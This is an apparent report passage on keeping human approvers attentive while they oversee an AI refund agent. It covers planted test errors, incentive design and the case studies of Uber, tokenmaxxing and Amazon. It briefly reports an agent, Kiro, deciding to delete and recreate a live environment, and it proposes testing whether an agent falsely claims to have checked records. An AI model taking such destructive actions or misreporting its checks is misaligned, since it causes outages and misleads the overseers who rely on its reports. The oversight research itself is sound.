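Planted errors also matter because people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. According to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first examined this in 2005. Their observers, who searched images for a target, missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

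Later studies found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes volunteers searching X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000. Experts are affected too. The trade report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which participants missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common. In a game covered by the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

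Researchers have proposed two reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, and they may demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second reason. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to answer "present", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

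If refund approvers behave the same way, someone who misses a duplicate refund may know what a duplicate looks like but no longer expect to see one. In that case, another lesson on duplicates would do little to help.

Reviewing a refund differs somewhat from searching an image, however. Caruso and colleagues also discuss experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, they stretched it to include borderline items. Approvers who rarely see fraud might likewise begin to refuse honest but unusual claims. The override rate could then stay at 6% while the agent improved, so a steady rate does not prove that supervision has stayed consistent.

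### What restores detection

Most attempted remedies have disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, but they also caused more false alarms.

Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation. They asked 60 volunteers to look for 20 cancers among 500 mammograms, and gave some of them false reports on their performance. Those told they were missing about 40% of cancers, when most people supposedly missed 20%, missed fewer afterwards but raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a cancer, but no better at recognising one. False praise had no detectable effect. A retailer shouldn't lie to its staff about their results, but another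 of the experiments suggests an honest alternative, because participants missed fewer cancers when the researchers first stressed the medical importance of the task. The retailer could similarly tell approvers what happened after real mistakes.

Some misses in simple searches happen because people see the target but answer too quickly. Kunar and colleagues let participants take back their previous answer. A refund desk could hold each approved payment for a minute so that staff can take back an approval.

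Planted targets have produced more encouraging results. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, but only 10% of the ordinary searches contained one. The researchers scattered 50 extra searches with a known target among 250 ordinary ones, and showed participants the target after each extra search. Participants then found more of the real targets, without more false alarms. In a later experiment that tracked eye movements, detection of real targets rose from 68% to 76%.

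Planted targets helped only when they resembled the real ones. When participants searched for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of the letters, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain the result. A refund desk that plants only duplicate refunds may therefore get better at finding duplicates but not refunds on the wrong order. The planted errors should cover every costly type of mistake in the logs, and the mix should change when the agent changes.

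Becker and colleagues recommend feedback after every planted target, especially a missed one, although planted targets helped somewhat without it. Caruso and colleagues, however, found that feedback after every search went with a stronger bias towards answering "absent". This is probably because, when targets are rare, feedback on every search mostly confirms that nothing was there, whereas feedback on planted targets reminds people that targets exist. The refund desk should therefore reveal each planted error immediately but not confirm every sound approval.

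Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five ordinary searches. Twenty planted errors among an approver's 600 monthly cases are only one in thirty, which may be enough to measure attention but too few to improve it. Matching the experiment's rate would require 120 planted errors a month, which would take each approver eight hours. For the largest refunds, a second approver may be a better use of that time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not increase the share of cancers found compared with having two people read each scan.

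### Fictional threats in airport screening

Airports have planted errors in live work for years. Their system, Threat Image Projection, adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require airports to use the system to train and monitor screeners. A screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

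Research cited by Becker and colleagues found that threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. These results are encouraging but hard to evaluate, because the performance data are classified and the airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways. Good scores on fictional threats also do not show how well screeners find real weapons that look different.

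Copying the idea in a live agent system is riskier because the payment system may send real money if an approver misses a planted refund. A fictional gun exists only in a picture, so missing it harms nobody. The planted refund should therefore exist only on the review screen and carry an identifier that the payment tool rejects. The stock system must not record a returned coffee machine, and no customer should receive an email about it. As with the training copy, a $1 test should come first.

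Planted cases can also disrupt supervision. An approver who sees one may stop the agent, which delays real customers. The screen should show that the case was a test as soon as the approver acts, and managers should treat the stop as correct. Approvers may dismiss a strange but real refund as "probably another test", so the playbook must require them to handle every case as real. The retailer should suspend planting during incidents and keep planted errors out of urgent decisions, such as product-safety warnings. It should use a separate copy of the system to test supervision of actions it can't safely block, such as deleting a database.

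Gaube and colleagues warn that attackers may target oversight itself, and a thief could use a tool that inserts false refunds into the queue. Only the auditor and one engineer should have access to the tool, and it should log every insertion. If developers use approval decisions to improve the agent, they have to exclude the planted cases, or the agent may learn from mistakes it didn't make.

Mitchell and colleagues would also test the agent this way, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file. At the refund desk, the auditor could create a test order with no payment history and see whether the agent reports that the history is missing or claims to have checked it and found no earlier refund.

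### The Uber test-vehicle death

Collecting evidence about supervisors is useful only if someone looks at it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A lone operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automation failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and concluded in 2019 that the operator had not been monitoring the road because she was distracted by a mobile phone.

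Uber had originally put two people in each test car but removed the second a few months before the crash. The NTSB also found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency and had no effective measures against it. Managers could review video of the operators afterwards but rarely did. According to the NTSB, removing the second operator made this weak oversight more harmful.

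The operator's job was more like the monitor's than the approver's, because it was mostly watching for something that seldom happened. But a retailer that logs every click and never examines the logs has the same problem as Uber's managers. The remedy is to give a named person a fixed review routine. For example, the auditor could re-review ten cases from each approver every Friday and tell the finance director whenever a week is missed. With three approvers, this would take about two hours a week, and it would replace most of the monthly sample.

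### Targets, surveillance and blame

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may start working to meet the measures instead of doing the careful review the measures are meant to reflect. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. If the agent owner demands an override rate of at least 5%, approvers can reach it by rejecting valid refunds. The risk is greater if pay depends on the rate.

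One safeguard is to use the override rate, review time and requests for evidence only as reasons to look more closely, and to base decisions on planted errors and re-review, which are harder but still possible to manipulate. Approvers will soon notice if planted refunds always arrive on Mondays or come from customers with no earlier orders, so the auditor should build them from old errors, vary their timing and use each one only once. Even then, a small team will talk, and some approvers may learn to spot the tests without getting better at finding real mistakes. A growing gap between how many planted errors they catch and how they do on blind re-review would be a sign of this.

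Measuring supervisors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, and a company may later use the data for appraisals. The retailer should tell staff what it records and that it plants errors, but not when it does so. It can give individual results to the approver and the auditor, show the department head only the team's figures, and delete individual records after six months. It doesn't need webcams or keystroke counts, because an approver's catch rate is better evidence of how well they supervise.

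These protections have limits. In a team of three, the department head can often guess whose results have fallen. Somebody who repeatedly misses dangerous errors should stop approving large refunds, so the retailer can't promise that the tests will have no consequences. But it can promise never to discipline anyone for a single miss, and to let people keep their pay if they move to other duties while retraining.

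The most serious objection is that overseers may become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers. Gaube and colleagues warn of this, and also that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator was at fault for looking at the phone, but did not decide how many people sat in the car or how often managers checked the recordings.

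Planted errors could make such scapegoating easier by giving the company a record of each person's misses. Before discussing a miss with an approver, the auditor should write down whether the evidence needed to catch the error was on the screen, how many cases were waiting, and whether the approver had the authority to refuse. The approver should be able to add their own account. Giving every approver the same planted error also helps, because a mistake that all three make probably has little to do with any one of them. These steps don't fully solve the problem while the auditor works for the company that designed the job, since blaming one employee is usually easier than changing the system.

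### Choosing a response

On monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The answers help an auditor identify the remedy for a missed error, as long as the auditor also considers how much time the approver had.

| Pattern | Probable problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misses cluster late in the shift or after long runs of approvals | Tired approvers stop noticing | A break at once, then shorter stretches or rotation to other work |
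| One approver opens the right record but misjudges the same type of error at any hour | A gap in skill | Retraining on that error, then a new test |
| Most approvers miss the same error, even on quiet days | The screen hides the evidence, or the rule is unclear | Redesign of the screen or playbook page |
| Everyone's catches fall when the queue is long | Too little time | A slower agent or more reviewers |
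| Re-review finds errors unlike any planted ones | The tests are out of date | New planted errors, and approval for more of the affected cases |

More disruptive responses should require more evidence. A break takes only a few minutes, so two missed errors in one morning are enough to justify one. Retraining takes hours and may embarrass the approver. An approver who catches 14 or fewer out of 20 errors could therefore be tested on another 20 first. If the total is then 28 or fewer out of 40, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because somebody with a true catch rate of 85% would score that low only about 1% of the time. A colleague should check that person's large approvals until the second round is complete, to protect customers.

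The owner can slow the agent as soon as the whole team starts catching fewer planted errors, and look for the cause afterwards. The owner can also use planted errors to correct the calculation of the safe operating speed, which was based on an assumed average of four minutes for a proper approval. If approvers need six minutes to catch 85% of planted errors, the three reviewers can handle about 860 agent actions a day instead of 1,180.

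A poor result also means that some payments already sent may be wrong. If an approver caught 17 planted errors in May but only nine in June, the auditor should recheck the largest refunds that person has approved since the May test, while the bank may still be able to recover some of the money.

If supervisors still catch few errors of a particular type after breaks, retraining, a new screen and a slower agent, the retailer should stop counting human approval as protection against that type of error. It can instead have software block the action or remove the agent's permission to take it.

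## How output targets weaken supervision

Breaks, retraining and a better screen will not help much if approvers lose money by checking carefully. A bonus for closed cases can have this effect, though few companies intend it. Economists explained why such bonuses can discourage careful work long before AI agents existed.

### One worker with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several parts, some of which the employer can't measure well. For example, critics argue that teachers paid according to test scores will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

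The refund approver's two tasks are closing cases and checking them. Call the attention the approver gives to closing *t₁* and the attention given to checking *t₂*. The retailer pays a fixed wage *β*, plus *α₁* for each unit of output and *α₂* for each unit of care. The cost of effort, *C*, depends only on the total, because a minute of either task is equally tiring. Leaving luck aside, the approver chooses *t₁* and *t₂* to make this as large as possible:

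*β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)*

If the retailer can't measure care, it can't pay for it, so *α₂* is zero. Moving a minute from checking to closing takes no extra effort and earns the approver *α₁* more. An approver who cared only about money would stop checking altogether, however small the bonus. If *α₁* is also zero, the approver earns the same either way and has no financial reason to ignore the playbook. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to money.

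Suppose the retailer pays $1 per closed case. A proper review of a large refund takes seven minutes, and a glance at the amount takes two. As long as cases are waiting, an approver can earn about $8.60 an hour in bonuses by reviewing properly or $30 by glancing. Each proper review takes five extra minutes, enough time to close two and a half other cases, so it costs the approver $2.50. If the retailer doubles the bonus to encourage hard work, that cost rises to $5. Most approvers also care about customers and their own reputation, so they will still do some checking, even though the bonus discourages it.

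Paying for care as well is difficult because audit results vary by chance. An audit may find three missed errors one month and none the next, so a bonus based on it makes the approver's income erratic. In the model, this costs *½rα²σ²*, where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *α* is the size of the reward and *σ²* is the variance of the measure. Doubling the reward quadruples that cost. The employer therefore has to keep the reward for care small, and then has to keep the reward for output small too, or the approver will give all their attention to output.

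The model predicts the direction of the change but not its size, and its prediction depends on the two tasks competing for time. That conflict would shrink if approvers had to take an angry call about every wrong refund they approved, because careful checking would then save them work later, but overpaid customers seldom call.

### Why it costs more to supervise a more reliable agent

The retailer might instead pay for good results, with a bonus whenever a case goes through without a failure. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that under this kind of scheme, motivating a person to look for an AI system's mistakes becomes more expensive as the system makes fewer of them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

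Suppose that checking a case properly costs the approver $0.50 in time and effort. It raises the chance of catching an error from 20% to 80%. The agent makes an error with probability *p*, and the retailer pays a bonus *b* if no error gets through. An approver who doesn't check misses 80% of errors, so the bonus arrives with probability 1 − 0.8*p*. For one who does check, the probability is 1 − 0.2*p*. Checking pays only if

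*(1 − 0.2p)b − 0.50 ≥ (1 − 0.8p)b*

which simplifies to

*b ≥ 0.50 ÷ (0.6p)*

| | Agent errs 5% of the time | Agent errs 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bonus without checking | 96% | 99.92% |
| Chance of the bonus with checking | 99% | 99.98% |
| Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | About $17 | About $833 |
| Expected bonuses for 600 cases a month | About $9,900 | About $500,000 |

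With the better agent, checking improves the approver's chance of a bonus by only 0.06 percentage points, so the bonus has to be enormous to make checking worthwhile for the approver. Yet if refunds average $900, each check prevents an expected loss of 54 cents and takes only 50 cents' worth of effort. The retailer would want the approver to check, but could not afford the bonus needed to motivate it.

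According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company in this position may reasonably delay adopting the better system, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. There is some evidence that worse AI keeps people more alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs, some of them with algorithmic recommendations. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent more time on the CVs and judged them more accurately than those with the higher-quality AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) also found, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Neither study tested a no-failure bonus, so they support the claim that effort falls as AI improves, but not the dollar figures.

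### The assumptions behind the $833

The first assumption is that the retailer can't see whether the approver has checked. If it could, it would pay 50 cents per check. Software can record that someone opened the payment history, but not that they read it.

The retailer also can't take money away from the approver. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, explicitly assume that no payment falls below zero. A fine of $833 for each failure would give the approver the same reason to check as the bonus. A careful approver would rarely pay it, so it would cost them an average of 17 cents a case. But even a careful approver misses one error in five, and few people would accept a job that charged them $833 for each miss. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine and may be one reason people check AI output without large bonuses, but it also gives them a strong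 reason to hide mistakes.

The formula also assumes that every wrong refund is discovered. If only half are, checking protects the bonus half as often, and the necessary bonus doubles to $1,667. The formula further assumes that the approver knows the error rate and cares only about money. A conscientious person will check for a smaller bonus, and a person who overestimates the error rate will also check more.

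The assumption that makes the most difference is the separate bonus for each case. Suppose the retailer instead pays one bonus for a month of 600 cases without a failure. At an error rate of 0.1%, an approver who checks everything has an 89% chance of getting the bonus, and one who checks nothing has a 62% chance. Checking all 600 cases costs the approver $300 in effort, so a large but affordable monthly bonus of about $1,120 is enough to make checking worthwhile. If the agent improves to one error in 10,000 cases, the required bonus rises to about $8,600.

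Pooling cases therefore delays the problem but does not remove it. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that depends only on accuracy, the payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. This includes rules that check a random sample of cases or compare one worker's answers with another's. If the rule pays in proportion to accuracy and the worker is indifferent to risk, the payment grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. The result does not apply to planted errors, because the company decides how common they are.

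The screen matters too, because under the formula a layout that halves the effort of checking also halves the bonus. Cachon similarly argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

### Usage targets at technology companies

In 2026 several large companies measured how much AI their employees used, and employees responded by using more of it, whether or not it was useful. Usage is a poorer measure than closed cases because it counts what goes into the work rather than what comes out of it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence, from a company that sells medical devices and required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant, but their monthly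 totals clustered at the threshold, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

The company then revised the scheme and cut the target to 100. Branches made the change at different times, which allowed the researchers to estimate its effect. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of that decline came from repeated or off-task queries. The change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because staff wasted less time, but the company had changed other parts of the scheme at the same time. The study shows that a target can produce a lot of unnecessary activity, though it did not measure mistakes or supervision.

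Employees at technology companies call this "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or small chunks of text, that AI models process. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by token use and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Meta had not ordered the leaderboard, but it had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026 and had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the highest performers. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

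Some engineers described their methods to the newsletter writer Gergely in *The Pulse*. One at Microsoft asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build throwaway features, and gave the agent tasks that would have been faster by hand, then watched it fail. At Salesforce, a tool showed engineers the minimum they should spend on two coding products, a total of $170. They could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed slightly above the average. These are a few anonymous accounts and can't show how common the behaviour was. The last Microsoft example is the most worrying for supervision, because an employee who starts unnecessary agents has more work to watch in the same amount of time.

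Many companies have since changed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T capped employees' AI use, and The Information reports that Walmart did too. Microsoft introduced limits in August and told engineers that tokenmaxxing was not its goal (Moore, 2026, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*). The companies seem to have done this mainly to save money. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes costs that rose without a similar rise in productivity. Caps can distort work too, for example if an engineer skips an automated review to save tokens.

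### What Amazon's outages can and cannot show

Amazon set a goal that 80% of its developers should use Kiro, its coding agent, every week, and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. 404 Media spoke to employees who had cheated to climb a company leaderboard, one of them after managers complained that the employee used AI too little. Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because the leaderboard had achieved its purpose. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that by October the company was warning engineers not to treat token use as a target.

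Amazon also had outages during this period, though the timing alone doesn't show that the targets caused them. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. Amazon replied that the cause was someone setting access permissions incorrectly, which could have happened with any tool, and that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region. It still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

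The accounts of the outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 differ even more. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one incident involved an AI tool, that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal page, and that AI wrote none of the code involved. According to Fortune (2026), an Amazon executive acknowledged in a note at the time that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

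These reports don't show that usage targets caused an outage. Nobody has published a comparison of teams with and without such targets. Amazon also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, which alone could have weakened review. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", but did not say that the target was the reason. A developer at Meta told Gergely that some serious incidents seemed to come from people who cared more about producing code than about its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict this, but it is one person's impression.

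David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, told Nolan that companies can easily measure a rise in throughput but not its consequences. The person credited with the output may also not be the one who repairs it. In a 2025 survey that Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. The effect on quality is harder to establish than this measurement problem and remains uncertain, because He and colleagues and Faros reached such different results.

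### Truck drivers and injury bonuses

Output pay has a much longer history in older industries such as trucking. Many American trucking companies pay long-distance drivers by the mile and pay little or nothing for the hours they spend waiting at warehouses. In 2018 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general estimated that a 15-minute increase in the average time trucks spend at a facility is associated with a 6.2% higher expected crash rate. Drivers may be speeding or driving tired to make up for lost income, but the correlation could have other causes.

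However, higher pay by the mile doesn't always make drivers less safe. *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006) studied a large company that raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39% in 1997. Crashes fell among the drivers who stayed, even after allowing for experience. The company still paid by the mile, so the simple two-task model predicts more haste. Perhaps drivers no longer needed as many miles to earn a decent living, or were more careful because they now had a better-paid job to lose. An approver with a good fixed wage may likewise ignore a small bonus that a badly paid colleague can't afford to lose.

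Bonuses for avoiding failure have a different weakness, because people can earn them by not reporting failures. In 2012 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, warned about employers who entered uninjured workers in a prize draw or paid a team a bonus if nobody got hurt. A large enough reward may discourage an injured worker from reporting the injury, and colleagues who stand to lose money may encourage the worker not to report it. In 2018 OSHA clarified that employers may run such schemes if they make sure workers feel free to report. The effect is plausible but not well measured. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found little research on how the schemes affect reporting.

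The monthly bonus of $1,120 would create the same temptation at the refund desk. Suppose an approver realises in the afternoon that a refund they approved that morning was a duplicate. The bank could perhaps still recall the $900, but the approver would lose the larger bonus by reporting the mistake. After one reported failure, the approver would also have no financial reason to check anything for the rest of the month.

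### Pressure without a bonus

Removing the bonus doesn't remove the incentive if fast workers still get the promotions. Suppose that closing 1,000 more cases a year raises an approver's chance of a promotion by 20 percentage points, and the promotion is worth $5,000. Each case is then worth $1 to the approver, the same as under the bonus. The promotion is worth more if the raise lasts for years. Managers may never notice that they have created this incentive, because it isn't written in any pay policy.

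Official assurances may not help much. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon told employees token use would not count in their performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching it anyway. One described "so much pressure" to use the tools. The Microsoft engineer who inflated their token use was fairly new to the company and worried about job security. The engineer had no interest in the leaderboard and only wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI. Executives' remarks add to the pressure. Munis quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year.

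A wall screen showing how many cases are waiting can create similar pressure at a refund desk. The number drops when an approver clicks quickly, but it doesn't change when somebody prevents a duplicate payment. Managers add slightly to the pressure when they thank the team for clearing the queue before a holiday or ask approvers to explain every pause of the agent. The playbook's four-hour limit can also become a target if people approve cases to avoid a late mark when they could have left them on hold.

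Some of the pressure comes from how companies build and buy agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers mostly judge agents by results such as speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. An agent owner who bought a product because it closes 900 cases a day will tend to blame a reviewer who holds up 50 of them for the shortfall.

There is much less evidence on these informal pressures than on pay. The accounts from Amazon and Microsoft are about how much people used AI, and no study seems to have tested whether a queue display or a manager's praise makes agent supervisors miss more errors. An owner can easily test the display's effect by hiding it on alternate weeks and comparing audit results.

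### The case for output targets

Slow review also harms people. One approver with three and a half hours of review time can handle 30 large refunds a day at seven minutes each. If the approver becomes more cautious and takes 14 minutes, 15 customers a day join a backlog, and after two working weeks 150 people are waiting for money the retailer may owe them. Some may be paying credit card interest while they wait. An approver on a fixed wage with no target might let this happen.

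Some checks cost more than they save. Even if the agent errs 5% of the time, a proper check on a $15 refund costs 50 cents and prevents an expected loss of only 45 cents. A target that pushes approvers to skip such checks saves the retailer money. But a bonus per closed case rewards skipping the check on a $900 refund just as much.

Targets can also get people to try tools they would otherwise ignore. Gil Luria, an analyst who criticised Amazon's token contest, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Many employees of the medical-device company first used the AI assistant after the quota was introduced. Shopify's early leaderboard also seems to have worked, according to Gergely, partly because the head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were doing with the tokens. Shopify later renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Meta's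 chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, but he gave no evidence for the figure.

Higher output can also pay for better supervision. If faster refunds save the retailer $5,000 a month, it could spend some of that on quicker alerts or another approver, either of which would raise the safe operating speed. This works only if somebody commits the money to supervision. Otherwise the savings are more likely to go towards next year's higher target.

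An output target is easiest to defend when mistakes are found quickly and cost little to correct, as when an agent drafts replies to customers and a clerk reads each one before sending it. It is harder to defend for large refunds, where mistakes take longer to find and cost more to correct.

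## Designing rewards for safe operating speed

A retailer that drops its bonus for closed cases must decide what to pay for instead. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight, but they don't specify the reward. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, so a company that needs oversight has to reward it explicitly. That is hard to do well because approvers can learn to satisfy almost any measure of careful work without working carefully.

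### Whom to reward, for what and over what period

The designer should start with the managers' rewards. An approver can skip a check, but the agent owner decides how many cases arrive each day and whether approvers also have to answer the phone. If the owner earns more when the agent closes more cases, approvers will feel pressure to work faster even on a fixed salary.

Customers need a correct decision and a reasonable wait, so the retailer should reward both, but only for work within the safe operating speed. No reward should depend on the override rate, the length of reviews, the number of times somebody stopped the agent or the number of mistakes staff reported. An approver can change all four without making better decisions, and a bonus for few stops or few reported mistakes would discourage people from stopping the agent or reporting mistakes.

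A month is too short to judge one approver, because someone who catches 85% of planted errors on average would fall short of a target of 16 out of 20 about one month in six. Pooling three approvers' results over a quarter gives 180 planted errors, enough to make bad luck a minor factor.

### Six ways to pay

| Option | What it encourages | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay with protected review time | No financial reason to rush | Skimming cases and resting |
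| Output that counts only up to the safe speed | Steady work, with nothing to gain from overload | Rushing to the cap; raising the cap by relabelling risky actions as safe |
| Output bonus paid only if oversight checks are passed | Speed, as long as the checks hold | Careful work until the pass mark, then haste |
| Bonus for each verified catch | Looking for errors | Refusing sound refunds; learning to spot the tests |
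| Equal team reward | Helping colleagues, sharing warnings | Leaving the checking to others; pressure to hide a colleague's mistake |
| Executive pay tied to safety | Budgets for staff and controls | Rewarding activity instead of results |

Flat pay is the safest starting point, since the two-task model shows that a bonus for the measurable task draws attention away from the other task. Flat pay works only if staff have time to review without constant phone calls.

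A cap on output removes the reward for overload but leaves a smaller incentive to rush, because approvers who finish early gain free time. If the retailer pays $1 a case for up to 30 large refunds a day, an approver who spends only two minutes on each earns $30 in one hour, while a careful colleague takes three and a half hours to earn the same amount. The owner also has a reason to argue for a higher cap, so somebody outside customer service should approve any change to it.

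Paying output bonuses only to staff who pass oversight checks is better than averaging output and safety scores. If a bonus weights output at 70% and safety at 30%, and each can score up to 200%, a manager with full marks for output and none for safety still receives 140% of the target bonus. Telukunta and colleagues avoid this problem in an index that scores how well companies control their agents. They give the weakest area most of the weight because strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another. Requiring a pass mark for oversight applies the same reasoning to pay, though nobody appears to have tested it on agent supervisors.

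Team rewards weaken each person's incentive. If three approvers split a $40 payment for catching an error, the one who found it receives about $13. But sharing the payment also gives an approver who notices a new kind of duplicate a reason to tell the others about it.

### What a catch has to pay

The contracting paradox made a bonus for avoiding failure absurdly expensive. A bonus for catching errors looks just as bad at first. Suppose again that a proper check costs the approver $0.50 in effort and raises the chance of catching an error from 20% to 80%. If a share *p* of the proposals is wrong and each catch pays *c*, checking is worthwhile when

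*0.8pc − 0.50 ≥ 0.2pc*, or *c ≥ 0.50 ÷ (0.6p)*

If one proposal in a thousand contains an error, the retailer must pay about $833 for each catch, the same as the no-failure bonus. But it pays the no-failure bonus on nearly every case, and the catch bonus only when somebody finds an error. A careful approver catches an error in 0.08% of cases, so the catch bonus costs an average of about $0.67 a case, compared with about $833 for the no-failure bonus.

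Of that $0.67, 50 cents covers the effort of checking. The other 17 cents is what an approver would earn without checking, by catching errors obvious at a glance, and the retailer can't withhold it from those who do check.

Planted errors make payments vary far less without changing the average. If the retailer turns 2% of cases into planted errors, about 2.1% of the proposals on the screen are wrong.

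| | No planted errors | Planted errors in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest payment per catch | $833 | About $40 |
| Expected payment per case | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Expected payment for 600 cases a month | $400 | $400 |
| Average catches in a month | 0.5 | 10 |
| Chance of a month without any payment | 62% | Almost none |

The expected payment stays the same because catches become about 21 times as common while each pays about one twenty-first as much. The approver now receives a fairly steady $400 a month, rather than receiving nothing in most months and $833 or more in the others.

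Yin and colleagues go further and pay the bonus only on planted errors. At the refund desk, the bonus for each catch would rise slightly, to about $42, but would no longer depend on how often the agent fails. In their simplest example, the effort a worker chooses equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the value of the bonus, so the AI's own error rate has no effect. Paying only for planted errors also stops approvers from collecting a reward for catching a false claim they asked a friend to submit.

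The theory assumes that workers know the bonus and the share of planted errors, and that they choose their effort to earn the most for the least trouble. Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data with simulated workers who behaved as the theory assumes. The tests show that the method can get more out of a labelling budget under those assumptions, but not how a real approver would respond to $42.

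### Paying for catches without paying for false alarms

A bonus for catching errors also rewards approvers who refuse everything. An approver who refuses all 600 cases catches every error and earns about $500 without checking anything. A careful approver earns $400 but puts in effort worth $300, so refusing everything leaves an approver about $400 better off.

The retailer could deduct money each time staff refuse a valid refund. A deduction of about 68 cents would make refusing everything no better than checking, but staff would still earn more by refusing doubtful cases without reading them. If a refund has a 20% chance of being wrong, refusing it at once is worth about $7.40 on average, while checking it first is worth about $5.85. A larger deduction would close that gap but would also punish staff who have honest doubts.

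Asking for proof is simpler. Yin and colleagues pay only when the worker submits the correct answer, so flagging a case as suspicious isn't enough. The reward scheme could likewise require the refund approver to enter the right amount and name the record that shows the error. An approver who hasn't opened the payment history wouldn't know, for example, that the customer received $140 on 3 May. The auditor should still re-review refusals, because a customer wrongly denied $300 is worse off than one who waits a day for it.

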